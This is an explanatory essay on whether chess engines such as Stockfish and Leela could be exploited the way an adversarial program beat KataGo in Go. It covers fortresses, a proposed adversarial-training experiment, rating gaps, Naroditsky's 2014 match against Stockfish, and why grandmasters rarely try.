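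Another replied that the players had already had years to do this and hadn't. People tend to overlook the same things, so adding more people helps less than one would expect. Similarly, programs that feed random or unusual inputs into old, carefully reviewed code often find faults that every human reviewer missed.

David Wu's account supports both sides. People noticed, without an adversary's help, that KataGo misjudged rings, but they didn't turn this into a way of winning.

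Chess may be in the same situation now. People know that engines misjudge fortresses and locked positions, but they have no reliable way to win by exploiting this. The lack of a reported method is still stronger evidence of safety in chess than it was in Go, because many chess players were actively looking for one. Anti-computer players studied engines for decades and found methods that worked, including the blockade that beat Rybka.

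But much of that effort was against engines that predate Stockfish's neural network. A new network can remove old weaknesses and introduce others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an attack that beat an early KataGo network didn't work well against later ones. Decades of failed tricks against older engines are therefore weaker evidence that the current Stockfish is safe than they seem.

Confident predictions haven't helped much either. One of the researchers behind the KataGo attack recalls that about half the people he spoke to beforehand thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, and the other half thought it obviously existed.

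### Are fortresses the chess version of rings?

Fortresses, like rings, are rare in self-play. People can often judge both at a glance, but engines can misjudge them even after a long search. In both cases, the network seems to rely on a rule of thumb that usually works, and training on examples helps but doesn't fully carry over to new ones.

This kind of misjudgment does more damage in Go than in chess. KataGo evaluates its ring as safe when the adversary is about to capture it, so it loses the group and usually the game. A chess engine facing a fortress evaluates a drawn position as winning. The defender has less material and usually can't leave the fortress without losing, so neither side can make progress, and the engine can draw by shuffling its pieces. The defender wins only if the engine makes a second mistake, as Rybka did against Nakamura.

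A fortress may not count towards an engine's exploitability. If perfect play from the normal starting position leads to a draw, an opponent who starts there and draws by reaching a fortress has only matched that result. A club player who did this in every game would gain many rating points, but the engine's exploitability would still be zero if nobody could do better than draw.

Trapped pieces and slow attacks on the king are closer to the rings in Go, because the engine rates a piece or king as safe when it is already in danger, as Stockfish did when Leela trapped its rook. A slow attack behind locked pawns could be even more damaging, since it can end in mate. If chess has a weakness like the ring, it is more likely to involve these positions than fortresses.

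### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would be to repeat the KataGo attack in chess. Researchers would freeze a Leela network and train an adversary to beat it from the normal starting position, using only legal moves. As in Go, they would start with a weak version of Leela and raise the difficulty as the adversary improved. They would then do the same with Stockfish, limiting it to a fixed number of positions per move.

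Raising the difficulty gradually during training matters a great deal. Timbers and colleagues' attacker did much better against AlphaZero at 800 visits per move when it had first trained against AlphaZero at one visit per move and the number was then raised gradually. A chess adversary might also need extra help early in training, because the Go adversary learned from lost games partly by predicting who would own each point, and chess has no direct equivalent. But draws would give a chess adversary something to aim for before it could win.

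The researchers would have to count wins and draws separately, because an adversary that drew every game would score 50% without beating the engine. If the adversary did win, they would also need to check that it lost to amateurs, as the Go adversary did. Then a person should try to copy its method.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* offers three standards for judging an engine's defence. A robust engine shouldn't make losing blunders that a human would avoid, an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computing to train, and the engine should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more.

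Both views allow for an adversary that beats Leela when Leela plays without search, because a network alone can make simple tactical mistakes.

| Test | If chess is really safer | If chess has been attacked less |
|---|---|---|
| Leela with a long search | Very few wins for the adversary, perhaps many draws | Frequent wins by a method that people can learn |
| Much more search for the engine | The remaining wins quickly disappear | The wins become less common but continue |
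| Stockfish at full strength | Almost no wins | Wins, though the adversary may take longer to train |
| Training the engine on the attack | The engine also handles new versions of it | A retrained adversary finds a version that works |

Unbalanced openings could show how much the possibility of a draw protects the engine. The researchers could start some games with the engine about a pawn behind, so that a smaller mistake would be enough to lose. If the adversary won many of these games but only drew from the normal position, the drawing margin would be protecting the engine. The researchers would still have to show that the adversary was exploiting a specific weakness, because a good enough player could win some of these games through ordinary play.

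A successful attack on a chess engine would be much clearer evidence than a failed one, because a failed search may have stopped too early. After repairing KataGo against the first adversary, the researchers considered cancelling the next training run, which then produced the ring attack. A convincing negative result in chess would need several adversaries with different starting points and a budget similar to that of the attack that beat KataGo.

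An adversary would probably beat Leela when Leela searches very little, and it might learn to draw against longer searches by blocking the position. Regular wins against Stockfish at full strength seem much less likely, because the adversary would need to find a weakness that loses the whole game and that Stockfish's very fast search misses. But before 2022, most people would have thought regular wins against KataGo at 10 million visits per move were about as unlikely.

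## Why don't grandmasters try to exploit engines?

A grandmaster who tried to beat Stockfish with strange moves would lose almost every game and draw now and then. Finding a real weakness would probably take more games than one person can play, and nobody offers a serious prize for it. Grandmasters gain much more by using engines to prepare for human opponents, and they save their unusual moves for those games.

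### How far ahead are the engines?

Magnus Carlsen led FIDE's rating list for December 2026 with 2804, ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Nakamura on 2792, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). In May 2026, CCRL (2026), a team that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its blitz list. Taken at face value, the gap is 988 points, which gives Carlsen an expected score per game of:

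1/(1+10^(988/400)) ≈ 0.0034

If he never won, he would get about one draw in 150 games.

But the two lists don't share a scale. CCRL calculated its ratings from nearly two million games among 2,782 programs, with no humans involved. It could add 300 points to every program's rating without changing any prediction about its own games, but the apparent gap to Carlsen would grow by 300. Carlsen also earned his rating in much slower games, while CCRL's programs get two minutes each plus a second per move on an older desktop processor.

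CCRL's rating lists also differ from one another. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Chess960, the variant with shuffled starting positions. The table shows how much the answer depends on the rating gap.

| Assumed gap | Expected score per game | Games per draw, with no wins |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.031 | 16 |
| 800 | 0.010 | 50 |
| 988 | 0.0034 | 150 |
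| 1,200 | 0.0010 | 500 |

Choosing a weaker engine wouldn't help much. Berserk 13, ranked tenth in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), is rated 3641, though on yet another scale.

A human's points would come almost entirely from draws, because even other top engines rarely beat Stockfish. The chess programmer Ed Schröder ran 27,000 fast games between a Stockfish development version and other engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358 (Schröder 2026, *Diary STC rating list*), so its opponents got 86% of their points from draws. They scored 36% overall, about 100 times Carlsen's predicted score.

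### What an attempt would take

To exploit an engine, a player needs to know a weakness, reach a position where it matters, and avoid serious mistakes. The best-known possible weakness is in positions with locked pawns. Even for a player who knows a weakness, the other two requirements are hard to meet.

Suppose the engine has a reasonable alternative at six points on the way to the target position, and at each point it plays the move the player wants 80% of the time. The player then reaches the position in about 26% of games (0.8^6).

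Memorising the engine's replies at home doesn't fully solve this. A user called IndigoEngun says in *[Outside the Box] Can brilliant Grandmasters crush Stockfish?*, a Lichess forum thread, that engines like Stockfish can switch between moves of similar value when they run on several processor threads. The user adds that Leela tends to stick to one idea in a given position, which would make it easier to target with a memorised line.

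The player also has to avoid mistakes. If each move has a 98% chance of being safe, the chance of 40 safe moves in a row is 0.98^40, or about 45%. At 95% per move, it falls to about 13%. For a 90% chance of getting through 40 moves, each move needs about a 99.7% chance of being safe. Multiplying the 26% chance of reaching the position by the 45% chance of avoiding a mistake gives about 12%, and even then the weakness may not be enough to win the game.

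These calculations assume that every move is equally risky, but in real games the risk varies. If Nakamura had a 98% chance of avoiding a mistake on each move, his chance of getting through his 271-move win over Rybka without one would have been about 0.4%. At 99.9% per move, it would have been 76%. Shuffling pieces behind locked pawns is much safer than playing in an open position, so closing the game also protects the human from their own mistakes.

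### Why a person can't search for the weakness

Most ideas for beating an engine won't work, and a person learns very little from each failure. Suppose one idea would raise a player's score from 0.3% to 3%, all in draws. The player would then draw 6% of games, and would need about 49 games to have a 95% chance of seeing even one draw. Testing 1,000 ideas this thoroughly would take 49,000 games.

Playing that many blitz games, at ten an hour for eight hours a day, would take more than 600 days. With 45 minutes per player and 30 seconds added for each move, a 60-move game can last two and a half hours, and the same number of games would take over 40 years. Schröder's test of a single version of Stockfish used more than half that many games.

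A grandmaster could save time by studying an engine's evaluations instead of playing full games. They could set up closed positions, look for scores that seem wrong, and play out only the promising ones. Kramnik had months with a copy of Deep Fritz in 2002 and used them well. But the grandmaster would still have to reach one of these positions in a game against the engine.

In Go, the attacking program found the weakness, and Pelrine then learned the method from its games. It would make sense to divide the work the same way in chess. Finding the weakness would then take a lot of computing power and experience training neural networks, and most grandmasters have neither.

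A new version of the engine might also remove the weakness while the player was still practising how to exploit it. Schröder tested a development version of Stockfish dated 11 January 2026. Testers were already rating Stockfish 18 by early February, and Stockfish 19 followed in September. IndigoEngun says that Leela's networks also differ slightly in their preferred moves and blind spots.

The player could keep using the old version, but beating it would impress fewer people. Broad weaknesses last longer. Players recommended closed positions against computers in the 1980s, and some still do.

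### A grandmaster with an engine on his side

Daniel Naroditsky's *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes one serious attempt. In July 2014, the American grandmaster played four games against Stockfish 5 with help from Rybka 3, which was then six years old. He doubted he would win but wondered whether a human could still outwit an engine in some positions.

The conditions favoured him in some ways. Stockfish had no opening book, and he could move the pieces around on his own computer while he thought. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. He lost three games and drew one.

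Naroditsky gives Stockfish a rating of 3290 and Rybka about 3050. A player rated 240 points lower should score about 0.2 points per game, so Rybka alone should have scored about 0.8 points in the four-game match. With a grandmaster choosing the moves, the pair scored 0.5. Four games are far too few to show that the grandmaster made Rybka weaker, but the result doesn't suggest that his judgment made up for the rating difference.

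In the first game, he followed Rybka's top suggestion on move 15 and lost a pawn. He then tried to lock the position and build a fortress. He closed the queenside against Rybka's advice, which left Stockfish free to attack on the kingside. Stockfish prepared the attack slowly and broke through.

Naroditsky nearly drew the second game. He chose a passive set-up with almost no open lines, and after 20 moves he couldn't see how Stockfish could make progress. He had about half an hour left, while Stockfish was nearly down to ten minutes. But Stockfish kept rearranging its pieces, and he grew tired and began to play quickly. On move 56, he played a pawn move that Rybka had briefly ranked first, and it lost the game. He thinks a simple waiting move would probably have drawn.

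In the third game, he tried to use his knowledge of openings by choosing one of the sharpest lines of the French Defence. He resigned after 27 moves. He got no warning from Rybka, which still rated the position as equal when, by his later analysis, he was already lost.

The fourth game came closest to an exploit. Naroditsky played the King's Indian Defence against Rybka's recommendations, and Stockfish closed the centre. Stockfish then made an exchange that doubled Naroditsky's pawns. Doubled pawns are usually a weakness, but these also blocked Stockfish's way through. Naroditsky locked the kingside on move 22. Stockfish kept rating its own position as better and shuffled its pieces for about 50 moves, until the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule.

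Naroditsky blamed himself for locking the position before preparing a pawn break, which could have let him play for a win. His analysis suggests that Stockfish might have held the draw anyway. It had misjudged the blocked position, as Rybka had in 2008, but it didn't ruin its position to avoid a draw.

Players on the computer-chess forum TalkChess have argued about which kind of position gives the best chance of beating an engine. In *Idea For A Way To Win Today*, Laight suggests making the position as complex as possible, so that the engine has too many moves to search deeply and the position may be too unusual for it to evaluate reliably. Laight mainly had games between programs in mind, and a human would have at least as much trouble with the complications as the engine.

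Carl Bicknell replied that engines now play well even in the most complex openings he knows. He called beating one "nearly impossible" if it has decent hardware, enough time and a free choice of opening, but said he would still try a blocked centre. Naroditsky's games fit Bicknell's advice better than Laight's. He lost quickly with the sharp opening, while closed positions brought him one draw and a near miss, although the first game shows that closing the position can also fail.

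IndigoEngun recommends that the human memorise a strong line, rather than play unusual moves, and hope that the engine follows it long enough to reach a draw.

### What about the people who say they have beaten Stockfish?

Many people say they have beaten Stockfish. Some have, but they usually played a weakened version. People most often confuse "Stockfish level 8", a Lichess difficulty setting that limits the engine's strength, with Stockfish 8, an old release of the full engine that is much stronger.

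top_igrok_best, in *How I won Stockfish level 8 from the starting chess position?!?!?!*, describes a win against the weakened version. The author chose a solid opening, exchanged pieces and blocked the board with pawns. By the author's account, Stockfish on Lichess resigns on move 151 even when it has the better position, so the human only has to survive until then.

Stockfish also made a real misjudgment in the game. It evaluated itself as 2.1 pawns ahead in a position that the author considers a draw. It also gave away a pawn rather than accept a draw under the fifty-move rule, much as Rybka had. The author later reported a second win, this time with Black and a clock running.

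If the account is right, this is a repeatable exploit of the bot on Lichess. But the win comes from a rule about resigning, and Stockfish without that rule would have played on. The first adversary against KataGo won in a similar way, by taking advantage of how the game ended rather than by playing better.

Short thinking time and slower hardware can weaken an engine as much as a lower difficulty setting. One user in the Lichess thread had watched a player beat "Stockfish8" on a live stream, but discounted the result because the engine had little time to think and was running on Lichess's servers instead of a powerful computer. People in the thread also had to clarify whether "Stockfish8" meant level 8 or version 8.

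A convincing claim to have exploited an engine would include the engine's version, settings, hardware and thinking time, along with every game the human played, because one selected win could be the only success in hundreds of attempts. If Carlsen had a 1-in-150 chance of a draw in each game, he would have about an even chance of getting at least one in 100 games without having found any weakness.

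### What would a grandmaster gain?

Chess professionals have had little reason to try to exploit engines since major matches between humans and computers ended in 2006. Tournament rules forbid players from using engines, so a grandmaster never officially faces Stockfish in a tournament, and beating it at home doesn't raise a FIDE rating.

Grandmasters can also earn more by playing other people. Sportal.bg reports that Alireza Firouzja won $80,000 in the first Total Chess World Championship Tour in 2026, while Kaufman's prize for beating Leela at odds was $300. The first person to beat a full-strength Stockfish repeatedly would become famous, and someone who streams chess for a living might find even a failed attempt worthwhile. But fame depends on success, and months of losing to an engine would take time away from preparing for opponents a grandmaster can beat.

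An exploit could be useful against online cheats who copy an engine's moves. top_igrok_best recommends blocking the position against them, because a cheat has to enter each move by hand and may run out of time. This tactic relies far more on the cheat's slowness than on any weakness in the engine.

Engines aren't good practice opponents either. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman writes in a ChessBase column that engines are either far too strong or have to play at reduced strength. Weakened engines tend to make moves that even a poor amateur would never consider, so games against them are poor preparation for playing people.

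According to Big Think, grandmasters no longer play against engines but use them extensively to plan their games. After one world championship game, the challenger Ian Nepomniachtchi said that he had studied every move of it beforehand. Markoš (2026), a former member of Slovakia's national team, writes in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno* that players hardly look for answers themselves any more and leave the search for objective truth to machines.

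Some strong players dislike this. A comment under Naroditsky's article quotes an interview with Ljubomir Ljubojević, who was ranked third in the world in 1983. He says that when he tested some of his intuitive moves with an engine, they weren't among its top four or five choices at first, but after 40 hours of analysis it ranked his move first.

Even if Ljubojević remembers this correctly, he found a move the engine underrated, which doesn't show that he could beat it. The engine's original choice may have been almost as good. He was also more worried about how engines affect young players, who look up an answer in a minute or two and stop trusting their own judgment.

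### Saving the strange moves for people

Heavy preparation creates a new problem for grandmasters, because their opponents use the same engines. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, told FiveThirtyEight that the deep preparation computers allow may lead to more draws (Fortune, 2016). If both players have memorised the engine's best moves, the game can reach a level position before either has to think.

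Crónica's *La IA en el Ajedrez (2)* (2026) says that several grandmasters sometimes choose imperfect, more human moves to complicate the game and confuse their opponents. They also hide their main lines and try to take the opponent out of familiar positions.

Speelman describes the same problem for the player whom the engine favours. A player may have prepared a wild position that the engine rates as good for them. If the opponent plays a move the player hasn't analysed, the engine's evaluation may be little help, even if the new move should lose.

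Suppose the engine's first choice leads to a well-known draw, worth 0.5. A surprising alternative is slightly worse and averages 0.45 if the opponent answers it well, but 0.65 if the opponent goes wrong. The surprise pays off when the opponent goes wrong more than a quarter of the time:

0.45 + 0.20 × p > 0.50, so p > 0.25

A tired grandmaster who has never seen the position might well go wrong that often, but Stockfish almost never would.

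A game between Evgeniy Najer and Caruana in Riga in November 2021 shows how quickly accuracy can fall after a computer-approved opening. According to Crónica's notes, both players followed the engine's line exactly until White's 22nd move, although only they know how much of it they had memorised. Caruana's next move was inaccurate, and he made a worse mistake ten moves later. Najer then had a winning position but threw away the win by recapturing a rook with a pawn instead of his bishop, and the game was drawn.

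After playing almost perfectly for 22 moves, two strong grandmasters made the kinds of mistakes that a surprise move is meant to provoke. Neither player used an unusual move to cause these errors, so the game doesn't show how well such surprises work.
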